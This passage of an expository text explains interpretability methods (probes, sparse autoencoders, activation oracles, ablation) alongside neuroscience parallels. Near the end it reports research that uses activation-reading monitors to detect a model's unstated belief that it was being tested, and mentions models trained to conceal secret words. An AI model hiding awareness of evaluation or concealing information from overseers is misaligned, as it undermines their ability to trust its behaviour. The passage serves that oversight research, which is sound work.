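The researchers also found that changing the weights that multiply massive coordinates raised the model's error more than changing the weights that multiply other coordinates. They take this as evidence that training actively keeps later layers from reading the massive coordinates. The size of the values alone could explain the result, since a small change to a weight has a larger effect when that weight multiplies a large number.

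### How an unread number can act through normalisation

A coordinate can affect the output even if every later matrix gives it a weight of zero. Llama 2 applies RMS normalisation before every attention block, every MLP block and the final matrix. This step divides each number in the stream by the root mean square of all of them:

x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

Suppose a stream holds two numbers, (1, 0), and is divided by its root mean square before a later layer reads only the first number. The root mean square is √(1/2), or about 0.71, so the layer receives 1/0.71 = 1.41. If the unread number rises from 0 to 7, the root mean square becomes √(50/2) = 5, and the layer receives 1/5 = 0.20, about a seventh of what it received before.

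A local measurement at (1, 0) would miss this, because a very small change to the second number hardly affects the root mean square. The same measurement at (1, 7) would detect an effect. But changing the 7 to −7 would make no difference, because the root mean square depends only on the square of each number.

In a realistic stream, this effect is small unless the unread number is large. Suppose a stream has 4,096 numbers, all of size 1. If one of them doubles, the others shrink by about 0.04% after normalisation. If it grows to 2,000, as a massive activation might, the others shrink about 31-fold. The read-blindness score does not include this effect because it is based on the weights alone. G includes it if J covers the normalisation step.

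Some neurons seem to work mainly in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identified neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly into directions that barely affect the final matrix's output. These neurons make the stream's numbers larger overall, so normalisation shrinks everything else, including the differences between token scores. This makes the probabilities more even and the model less confident. Someone who looked only at the final matrix would miss this effect and conclude that the neurons do almost nothing.

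*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this explanation by removing the three strongest such neurons from GPT-2 Medium, which uses a similar step called LayerNorm. The entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over tokens, fell by more than 3%, while its prediction error changed by only 0.1%. The effect was similar but smaller in a model that was trained further but kept LayerNorm. Removing the same neurons changed neither measure in a version trained to work without LayerNorm.

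## Brain activity that does not reach behaviour

Neurons can be active without visibly affecting behaviour. Researchers have found such activity in monkeys about to move, and in patients with brain injuries who do not respond at the bedside.

### Preparing to reach without moving

Motor cortex sends commands towards the muscles through the spinal cord, and its neurons become active well before a movement starts. In an example from *When preparation pays off* (Churchland, 2024), these neurons are already firing in someone who is about to reach for a snack but has not yet moved their arm. The traditional explanation was that this preparatory activity is a version of the activity that drives the movement, but too weak to make the muscles contract.

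Kaufman, Churchland, Ryu and Shenoy proposed a different explanation in *Cortical Activity in the Null Space* (2014). They treated the activity of the muscles as a weighted sum of the activity of the neurons:

m = Wn

This has the same form as the equation for sensors outside the head, with muscles in place of sensors. Suppose there is one muscle and two neurons. The neurons' firing rates are n₁ and n₂ spikes per second above or below their resting rates, and m = n₁ + n₂.

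| Moment | n₁ | n₂ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing to reach left | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Preparing to reach right | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Reaching | +10 | +10 | 20 |

The monkey's planned reach can be read from either neuron, but the muscle receives nothing until both neurons fire faster together. Neuroscientists call the direction (1, −1), in which one neuron speeds up as the other slows down, output-null because its effects cancel at the muscle. They call the direction (1, 1), in which both speed up, output-potent. Under the traditional explanation, preparation would look more like (+3, +3), a small step in the output-potent direction.

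Real activity usually combines a null part and a potent part. The rates (12, −8) are the sum of a null part, 10 × (1, −1), and a potent part, 2 × (1, 1), so the muscle receives a drive of only 4. The squared length of the null part is 200 and that of the potent part is 8, a ratio of 25. Kaufman and colleagues compared the two parts of the recorded activity similarly, using the variance in each.

*Cortical activity in the null space* (Lebedev, 2017), a commentary with the same title as the original paper, describes the experiment. The monkeys held one hand still and kept their eyes on a central point while a target was visible, then waited for a signal before reaching to the target along a straight or curved path. The researchers reduced the recordings of many neurons to a few combined signals, then used linear regression to find the weights W that best predicted muscle activity during the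 reach. When they applied the same weights to the waiting period, the predicted muscle activity was very small, and most of the neural activity lay in the null space of W. They had fitted W only to the movement, so they had not chosen the null directions to suit the waiting period.

A similar pattern appeared between premotor cortex and primary motor cortex. Weighted sums of premotor activity predicted activity in primary motor cortex, and much of the preparatory activity in premotor cortex cancelled out in those sums.

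### Disputes over the cancellation

Lebedev points out that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues had already used the same kind of weighted sum in a very similar task and reached a different conclusion. Their sum pointed towards the target while the monkey was still waiting, so at least some of the preparatory activity was output-potent.

Eye movements could explain the difference. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep looking at the centre, while Georgopoulos's could look at the target. Gaze and attention both change how neurons in these areas fire, so the supposed null activity might have reflected where the monkeys were looking and attending rather than a mechanism for keeping the arm still. Alternatively, eye movements may have distorted Georgopoulos's result. Lebedev suggests running Kaufman's analysis on the older data.

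Lebedev also objects that regression weights need not match real connections. The activity of a neuron and a muscle can rise and fall together because both depend on something else. Weights fitted to one task often fail on a very different one, such as walking backwards instead of forwards, so it isn't surprising that weights fitted to reaching predict little during waiting.

Fakharian, Shoup and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* by measuring the weights separately. They recorded 520 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in marmosets making quick eye movements. An input called a climbing fibre briefly stops a Purkinje cell's ordinary spikes about once a second, at unpredictable moments. When this happened during an eye movement, the eyes strayed slightly in a direction specific to that cell. When it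 happened to two cells at once, the eyes strayed by about the sum of the two cells' effects.

The researchers then added up the cells' spikes, weighted by these directions. The effects at right angles to the intended movement cancelled throughout. The effects along its path returned to zero as the movement ended, although many cells kept firing at altered rates long afterwards. They also compared two groups of cells whose firing changed by similar amounts. One group's combined signal was about twice as large as the other's, because its cells' effects cancelled less. The size of a cell's response therefore did not reliably indicate its importance, as with the D units in the six-unit network.

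This is good evidence that brains use cancellation, but it comes from the cerebellum and does not settle what happens in motor cortex. The calculation also depends on the assumption that the cells' directions were evenly spread, and each measured effect probably came from several cells that fell silent together.

### Activity that waits for another signal

Preparatory activity can fail to cause movement for reasons other than cancellation. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied the part of monkeys' frontal cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving target. Neurons there become more active while the monkey looks at a stationary spot and expects it to move. This activity resembled the activity during eye movement, so a null space could not explain why the eyes stayed still.

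They propose that these neurons control how strongly the eyes respond to motion. In simplified form,

eye speed = gain × target speed

Preparation raises the gain applied to the target's motion, but the product is zero while the target is still. To test this, the researchers gave the target brief pulses of motion during the wait, at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds. Identical pulses produced faster eye movements later in the wait, when the neurons were more active. The average response was 3.02 degrees per second when the monkeys expected fast targets and 2.27 when they expected slow ones, and the neurons' activity changed in the same direction. The researchers measured the responses to pulses and recorded the neurons in separate sessions, so the evidence for the gain signal consists of these parallels.

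A behavioural test can detect this kind of preparation if it includes a moving target. The set of changes in brain activity that do not affect behaviour depends on which situations the investigator considers, as does the behavioural null space of a neural network.

Whether activity counts as null also depends on which output the investigator considers. *Mapping neural subspace dynamics* reports recordings from mice that had to wait before licking. The neurons that connect motor cortex directly to movement centres in the medulla (the lowest part of the brain) and spinal cord carried both null and potent activity, in proportions that the researchers could not distinguish from those in motor cortex as a whole. Circuits in the medulla retained some of the null activity and filtered out the rest, so some activity that does not move the tongue is still available to the next stage of the system.

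Output-null activity can also affect behaviour later. Churchland describes preparation as the first stage in the chain of events that generates a movement. Preparatory activity is like the state of the four memory cells in which p is 1 and r is −1, where the first output is zero but later outputs are not. How circuits switch from null to potent activity was still an open question when Alyahyay, Ammer and colleagues (2026) studied it in rats in *Mechanisms of Premotor-Motor Cortex Interactions during Movement Initiation*.

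### What one brain area passes to another

One brain area may also respond to only part of another's activity. João Semedo and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in V1 and V2, two connected areas of visual cortex. Neural activity fluctuates even when an animal sees the same image many times, and they tested which of these fluctuations in V1 predict those in V2 (Simons Foundation, *Brain Areas May Use “Subspace” Communication to Talk to One Another*, 2019).

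Semedo and colleagues used reduced-rank regression, which *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) calls the most popular method for this purpose. It predicts every V2 neuron from the same few weighted sums of V1 activity. Suppose V1 has three neurons with firing rates a, b and c, and two V2 neurons have the rates 2(a + b) and −(a + b). The sum a + b predicts both. If c changes, or if a rises while b falls by the same amount, neither V2 neuron changes. Semedo and colleagues call such directions of change in V1 activity private. The directions that predict V2 activity form the communication subspace.

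On average, Semedo needed 2.2 weighted sums of V1 activity to predict V2, but 3.5 to predict a second group of V1 neurons. V2's own activity varied in about 5.0 directions, compared with 3.7 for the second V1 group, so the difference was not because V2 was simpler. The largest fluctuations in V1 were often not the ones that predicted V2.

These numbers probably underestimate the size of the communication subspace. With 100 trials, the method found about one predictive direction for each group, and it found more with additional trials. A direction can therefore look private because there were too few trials to reveal its effect. It may also affect V2 neurons that nobody recorded, or a different brain area. Byron Yu, one of the study's leaders, suggested to the Simons Foundation that each downstream area might have its own communication subspace.

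The subspace can also change. Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022), in *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, briefly silenced one visual area in mice while recording another, which tests cause and effect more directly than regression does. The set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second, and some effects changed even faster when the image predicted a reward. A pattern of activity that has no effect at one moment may therefore have one shortly afterwards.

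### Patients who follow commands only in a scanner

Doctors diagnose a vegetative state when a patient seems awake but does not respond to a long series of questions and requests. Ledford's *Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate* quotes the neuroscientist Adrian Owen as saying "it's a diagnosis made on lack of evidence". A patient who is aware but can't move would not respond either.

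In 2006 Owen and colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through her home. They scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Imagining tennis activated a region involved in planning movement, while imagining walking through her home activated regions involved in navigation. The patterns matched those of healthy volunteers.

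Critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered these patterns automatically. Owen's team replied in *Response to Comments on “Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State”* (2007) that further data ruled this out and the simplest explanation was that the patient was aware. Experiments can test whether the activity depends on the instruction or just on the word. It is harder to determine whether following an instruction proves consciousness. The unfolding argument concerns a more general version of this question.

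A later study made the automatic explanation less plausible. According to the review *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*, 5 of 54 patients could deliberately change their brain activity, and one used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions. A reflex response to a word would not produce correct answers, because the patient had to choose what to imagine.

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) combined data on 353 adults from six centres. Examiners who did not know the scan results used a standard bedside scale to check whether each patient followed commands. Within a week of that examination, each patient had fMRI, EEG or both while receiving commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand". The table shows how many patients responded on at least one test.

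| Tests given | No visible response to commands | Visible response to commands |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI only | 11 of 61 (18%) | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| EEG only | 13 of 101 (13%) | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Both | 36 of 79 (46%) | 25 of 43 (58%) |
| All patients | 60 of 241 (25%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

A quarter of the patients who did not follow commands at the bedside followed them in their brain activity. This group included patients with some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 who were in a coma or vegetative state, 28 did, or one in five. *Can she hear me?* therefore slightly overstates the proportion when it applies "up to 1 in 4" to patients in a vegetative state.

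The tests missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who could visibly follow commands, as the right-hand column shows. The tasks require a patient to understand an instruction, remember it and keep following it for minutes, which is harder than squeezing a hand once. The researchers also set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. Even among healthy volunteers, detection rates in the centres' earlier studies ranged from 70% to 100%.

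A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient can't follow commands. If the tests had no false positives and the same low detection rate for hidden command-followers as for visible ones, the 60 patients detected in the group of 241 would imply that about 156 could follow commands. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether hidden and visible command-followers are equally easy to detect.

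The positive results also need some caution. Agreement between fMRI and EEG was barely better than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuates or that the methods measure different things, but false positives would also lower the agreement. The share of hidden command-followers ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently. The true share among all such patients could be well above or below 25%.

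### Why researchers could find this activity

In both cases researchers had examples of what they were looking for. Kaufman and colleagues could estimate which directions drove the muscles only because they had recorded the monkeys moving, which gave them muscle activity to fit the weights to. The fMRI researchers chose in advance which brain regions to examine, and tested their methods on healthy volunteers who could confirm that they were following instructions. Their tests could easily miss an aware patient who no longer understood speech.

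The activity was also still connected to behaviour, or could be again. The monkeys' preparation led to a reach moments later. Bodien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which patients with hidden responses tended to recover faster and were doing better a year after their injury. The patient who answered questions did so through a scanner instead of by moving. By contrast, unit C of the six-unit network has an outgoing weight of zero, so its activity could not affect the output at any later time or with any new input.

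## What a probe on activations can and cannot find

The fMRI researchers could detect hidden responses because they knew what they had asked each patient to imagine. Training a probe on a neural network requires the same kind of knowledge, because someone has to label the inputs used to train the probe.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether unit C of the six-unit network carries information about whether x is above 0.5. A linear probe takes four steps:

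1. Choose some inputs and label each one "yes" or "no".
2. Run the network on each input and record C's activation a, which is 2x.
3. Look for a weight w and a bias b that make the score s = w·a + b positive for "yes" inputs and negative for "no" inputs. A common method, logistic regression, turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible.
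4. Measure the accuracy on held-out inputs, which played no part in step 3.

With w = 10 and b = −10, an input of 0.6 gives an activation of 1.2, a score of 2 and an 88% probability of "yes". An input of 0.4 gives a score of −2 and a probability of 12%. The probe classifies every input except 0.5 correctly, even though C has no effect on the output.

A probe on several units multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the products. Held-out data become more important as the number of weights grows, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can perfectly separate up to 4,097 typical examples even if their labels are random.

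The table shows the best accuracy a linear probe on a single unit can reach when x is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Unit | Activation | Is x above 0.5? | Is x above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D1 or D2 | x, 2x or 3x | 100% | 100% |
| B | Always 0 | 50% | 99% |
| E | 0 up to 0.99, then x − 0.99 | 51% | 100% |

The probe does as well on C and the D units as on A, which alone accounts for the output when the input is below 0.99. B's activation never changes, so a probe on B must give the same answer for every input. Its 99% in the last column comes from always answering "no", which is why investigators need to compare a probe's accuracy with that of guessing. If the recordings include no input above 0.99, E's activations are also all zero, and no probe can distinguish E from B.

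### What a probe misses

The investigator has to choose a property before training the probe. Researchers who hide a behaviour in a model know what triggers it and can label the inputs to match. Someone who doesn't suspect that anything unusual happens above 0.99 has no reason to try that label.

A linear probe can also miss a property that the activations fully determine. Suppose two units are each either on or off, all four combinations are equally common, and the property holds when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly.

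Information may also be spread across several units. If one unit's activation is a random number r between 0 and 100 and another's is r + x, neither reveals much about x, but subtracting the first from the second gives x exactly. A linear probe on both units would find x, but a probe on either unit alone would miss it. In a transformer, the pieces could be in different layers or belong to different tokens.

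*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a possible case of probes missing something a model uses, in image transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from the object tokens. But replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another image changed the model's answer, so the tokens helped produce it.

### When the probe does the work

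A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can solve the example with the two on-or-off units, but it may also compute things that the network doesn't. If two units hold the numbers p and q, a large enough probe can learn to predict pq, even if the network never multiplies them. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may pick up something that is only correlated with the property. For example, a probe for parts of speech might rely on how common each word is.

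In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on probes called a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't prevent this, because they contain many of the same words. Hewitt and Liang judged a probe by the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels, the 97% would be weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

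A control task can't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The probe on C has only one weight and one bias, so it couldn't memorise random labels for many values of x. It would pass the control task even though no later part of the network reads C.

### Convincing results from random networks

Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is needed. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places each have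 a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing by accident, about ten will pass.

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative. In cross-validation, a simple probe also predicted whether held-out sentences were positive or negative better than chance.

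The correlations could be accidents, like the salmon's, but the probe's result probably has a different cause, since an accident should not carry over to held-out sentences. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a sentence containing "boring" still produces different activations from one containing "superb". The words carried information about sentiment, and enough of it survived for the probe to use. Similarly, if the six-unit network had random positive weights and no biases, a probe on any unit could still read x perfectly.

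Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend using the random network as a baseline. They found that this removes some false discoveries from probing and makes the measured effects much smaller, but they call it "a very low bar". The comparison can show that training made a property easier to read, but not that the network uses the property.

### Information that the network does not use

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes could read many properties of a puzzle from the activations of a network that solves Sudokus, mazes and visual puzzles. But removing the directions that the probes had identified affected performance only weakly, often no more than removing random directions did. The counting study also found unused information. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but replacing those tokens no longer changed the answer.

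Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing with ablation more systematically in four image classifiers. They divided the units in each layer into 16 equal groups by average activity and by selectivity, meaning how much a unit's response to one class of image differs from its response to the rest. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated each group and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

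Probes did best on the most selective groups, but removing a group of this kind usually did little damage. In general, the largest drops came from removing units that were both highly selective and highly active. In AlexNet, removing one such group in the third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, while no group moved "junco", a bird, by more than 60. A small drop doesn't prove that the network didn't use the group, because other units may have compensated for its loss.

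Even when a network does use a property, the probe's weights can point to the wrong units. Below 0.99, the activations of A, B, C, D1, D2 and E are x times (1, 0, 2, 3, 3, 0). A probe predicts x exactly if

w_A + 2w_C + 3w_D1 + 3w_D2 = 1

so it could put all its weight on C. If an experimenter then pushed the activations in the direction of the probe's weights, only C would change, and the output would stay the same.

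Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which makes the weights proportional to (1, 0, 2, 3, 3, 0). The activations move in this direction when x changes, so pushing them that way changes the output just as a real change in x would. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) similarly found that, in a toy transformer and in Llama-2-7B, probes without a penalty predicted their targets but failed this kind of test, while ridge probes selected using interventions mostly passed. But in the toy network here, the ridge weights are still largest for the D units, whose effects cancel, and smallest for A among the units that fire.

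### Methods that need no labels

Researchers also look for structure in activations without choosing a property first. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a list of activations h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list:

h ≈ b + z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

The d's are the features, and the z's are their strengths, most of which are zero for any given input. Training adjusts the features to minimize the squared difference between h and the sum. The autoencoders in Delisle and Tan's *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have four times as many features as h has numbers, but use at most 64 features at once.

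The squared difference depends on the size of an activation, not on its effect on the output. In the six-unit network, a single feature in the direction (1, 0, 2, 3, 3, 0) reproduces every activation except E's. Over inputs from 0 to 1, an autoencoder that ignored E would still explain about 99.99998% of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), although E doubles the output at x = 1. C and the D units make up 96% of the variance but have no net effect on the output.

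Massive activations cause a similar problem in language models. Delisle and Tan studied the middle layers of ten models, where 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can get an excellent score by reproducing that direction while missing much of the rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of what lay outside the main direction. Across the models they tested, the share missed was between 12% and 33%.

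Other recent figures are similar. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that eight training runs left about 11% of the variance unexplained at one layer and 15% to 16% at the next. The unexplained share depends partly on the range of text the autoencoder has to cover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained autoencoders on text from one subject area, and they explained 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones for the same Gemma 2 models. These percentages don't show how important the missing part is. It could be activity that later layers don't use, or it could include something like unit E.

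The features can also be misleading when the reconstruction is good. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can reproduce it with a strength of 10. Two features pointing along (1, 1) and (1, −1) can also reproduce it, each with a strength of about 7.1, because their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions have zero error, so training can settle on either. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, 5) or (5, −5), so each feature looks important partly because it was cancelling the other's second coordinate.

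Delisle and Tan found this along the main direction. In GPT-2, they ranked features by how much damage removing them caused. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no match in another autoencoder that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Penalising the total strength favours the single feature in the example, because 10 is less than 7.1 + 7.1. With such a penalty, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so the error was almost no guide to which features would reappear.

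### Features of the activations or of the model

An autoencoder trained on one layer's activations has no information about what later layers do with them. If an engineer changed C's outgoing weight from 0 to 1, the network's output would change from x to 3x for x below 0.99. The six units' activations would not change, so neither would the autoencoder. Its features describe the activations, which may be organised differently from the model's computation.

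Some of the structure an autoencoder finds in activations may come from the data rather than the model. Suppose a model receives people's heights and weights and uses each separately. Taller people tend to be heavier, so an autoencoder might learn a feature for large people, although nothing in the model combines the two numbers. Or suppose the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder that favours few active features will tend to learn one feature for each combination, such as "red square", because separate features for colour and shape would require two active features per input.

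Defenders of these methods can reply that such features are still useful. Finding that a model represents red squares tells an investigator something true about it, even if the model divides up the information differently. The investigator can also change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows why that check is worth making. It ranked an autoencoder's features by how closely they matched a probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's output was to them, and the two rankings overlapped only weakly. Ablating features that ranked highly on both changed the output much more often than ablating the same number that ranked highly only for matching the probe.

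Another response is to supplement activations with information from later layers when looking for features. Anthropic's Jacobian lens measures how later layers respond to small changes in an activation, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations and gives little weight to the groups that produce poor readouts. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Like other methods that measure responses to small changes, this approach can miss a dormant component.

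### Translating activations into text

Interest in reading activations has grown as models have become better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this improvement as a reason for Anthropic to work on monitors that inspect activations. Some of the newest tools describe activations in ordinary language.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) includes an informal test in which a model described the film *Her* and got 3 of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

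A correct answer from an oracle is hard to interpret because the oracle may have computed the answer itself, like the flexible probe that multiplies p and q. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) studied when to trust an activation oracle's answers in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*. They fine-tuned models on secret words that the models did not reveal in their outputs, then asked four oracles to recover the words. When the investigator could list every possible answer in advance, scoring each one directly gave the best-calibrated confidence. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed, after tuning on five known secret words. Both methods need some prior knowledge of what the answer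 might be.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require choosing a question in advance. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions left 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The objective is again squared error, so it also gives more weight to large activity.

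The researchers used the tool to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any token's description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. The method also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The rate of flagged responses rose when the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it.

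The method also missed cases. On one evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned that suspicion. The 50 sampled tokens often did not include the place where the model wrote this, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention it.

The developers advise caution with individual statements because the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training did not make them less frequent. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The team therefore reads the descriptions for themes and confirms important findings by other methods. They could measure the rate of false claims only for claims about the text, because nobody has a comparable record of what the model was thinking.

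They are also wary of activation oracles. When they trained some, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points either way, and the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers. An oracle can build a plausible answer from cues in the question, so an unprompted description that mentions something is stronger evidence than an answer to a question about it.

### Networks that match on every activation at one input

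Reading every activation on an input perfectly would still not determine all of the network's behaviour. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks and close relatives. The result applies at any input x where no hidden unit is exactly at its threshold and small changes to x affect the output, provided each first-layer unit's weights and bias can vary independently. Some arbitrarily small changes to these weights and biases then leave every activation and the output at x the same, but change the output at inputs arbitrarily close to x.

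The proof changes a unit's incoming weights and adjusts its bias to keep its activation at x the same. In the six-unit network, unit A computes relu(x). If it is replaced with relu(1.2x − 0.1), both versions of A give 0.5 at x = 0.5, so all six activations and the output are the same in both networks. At x = 0.6, the original network outputs 0.6 and the new one outputs 0.62. Using relu(1.002x − 0.001) would be a smaller change, but the networks would still differ at every nearby input.

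This construction doesn't work for image networks whose first layer applies the same filter across the whole picture, because the units share their weights. For these networks, Armenta gives another construction that changes only the outgoing weights of the last hidden layer. If two units in that layer have activations of 1 and 2, adding 0.2 to the first unit's outgoing weight and subtracting 0.1 from the second's leaves the output unchanged, because 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0. At a nearby input where the activations are 1.1 and 2, the output changes by 0.02. The original and modified networks have the same hidden activations on every input, so only their outputs or weights can reveal the difference.

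The theorem concerns recordings from one input. Recordings from more inputs can determine the weights of many networks, but not those of a ReLU unit that never fires on the inputs tested. If every test input is below 0.9, unit E could have a threshold of 0.95 or 0.99, and its recorded activations would be zero either way.

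## What removing or replacing parts can and cannot show

Removing or replacing an activation can test whether the rest of the network uses it, which recordings alone do not show. The result depends on the value the investigator substitutes and on how the other parts respond.

### How ablation and patching work

An investigator ablates a component by running the network twice on the same input, overwriting the component's activation in the second run, and comparing the two outputs. The result depends on the replacement value. In the six-unit network, unit A's activation is x, which averages 0.5. When x = 0.5, replacing A's activation with its average changes nothing, although A produces the whole output. Replacing it with zero changes the output from 0.5 to 0. Investigators therefore average the change in output over many inputs, and may also use resample ablation, which takes replacement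 values from runs on other inputs.

Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on a second input. Suppose the network is running on x = 0.3 and the replacements come from a run on x = 0.8. Patching A changes the output from 0.3 to 0.8, which shows that A carries x to the output. Patching C leaves the output at 0.3. Patching D1 alone gives 0.3 + 2.4 − 0.9 = 1.8, which neither input produces, because D1 and D2 no longer cancel.

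### Two pairs that single removals misjudge

Suppose a network computes y = max(a, b), where units a and b both equal x and x is positive. Each unit backs up the other. The table compares this pair with the cancelling pair D1 and D2 for x below 0.99.

| Removed | Output with the backup pair | Output with the cancelling pair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | x | x |
| One unit | x | −2x without D1, 4x without D2 |
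| Both units | 0 | x |

Removing one unit at a time suggests that neither backup matters, although together they produce the whole output. It also suggests that both D units matter, although together they contribute nothing.

The cancelling pair is the easier case because the effects of removing each unit add. Removing D1 lowers the output by 3x and removing D2 raises it by 3x, so the sum correctly predicts that removing both changes nothing. In the backup pair, removing either unit alone has no effect, so the sum wrongly predicts that removing both has none. An investigator who doesn't already know that the effects add has to remove both units together to learn their combined effect.

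The number of combinations grows quickly, as the table shows for the attention heads of two language models.

| Model | Heads | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 178,433,024 |

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, took about 180 seconds on one graphics processor to remove each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn, using 48 prompts. At that rate, testing every pair would take about a day, and testing every triple about a year. Testing every triple would still miss four units that all backed one another up, because removing any three would change nothing.

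### Removing transistors from a known chip

Removing a single part can be misleading even when the effect is clear. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start.

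Nearly half of the removals had no effect, nearly half stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only some of them. The transistors carry out simple logical operations, and none is dedicated to a game, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was a "Donkey Kong transistor". The removals correctly showed which transistors each game needed, but not what those transistors did. They also didn't show that the transistors whose removal had no effect were useless, since another program might need them.

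### Self-repair in language models

Language models also have parts that compensate when others are removed, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named one form of it in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when an experimenter ablates the layer and lets later layers respond.

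For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large if ablation also deprives later layers of something they need. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Ablation would therefore make a layer that adds 1 to the score appear to add only about 0.3.

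An earlier study of GPT-2 Small by Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads. They suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off. McGrath's model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

### Finding backups by removing the main parts first

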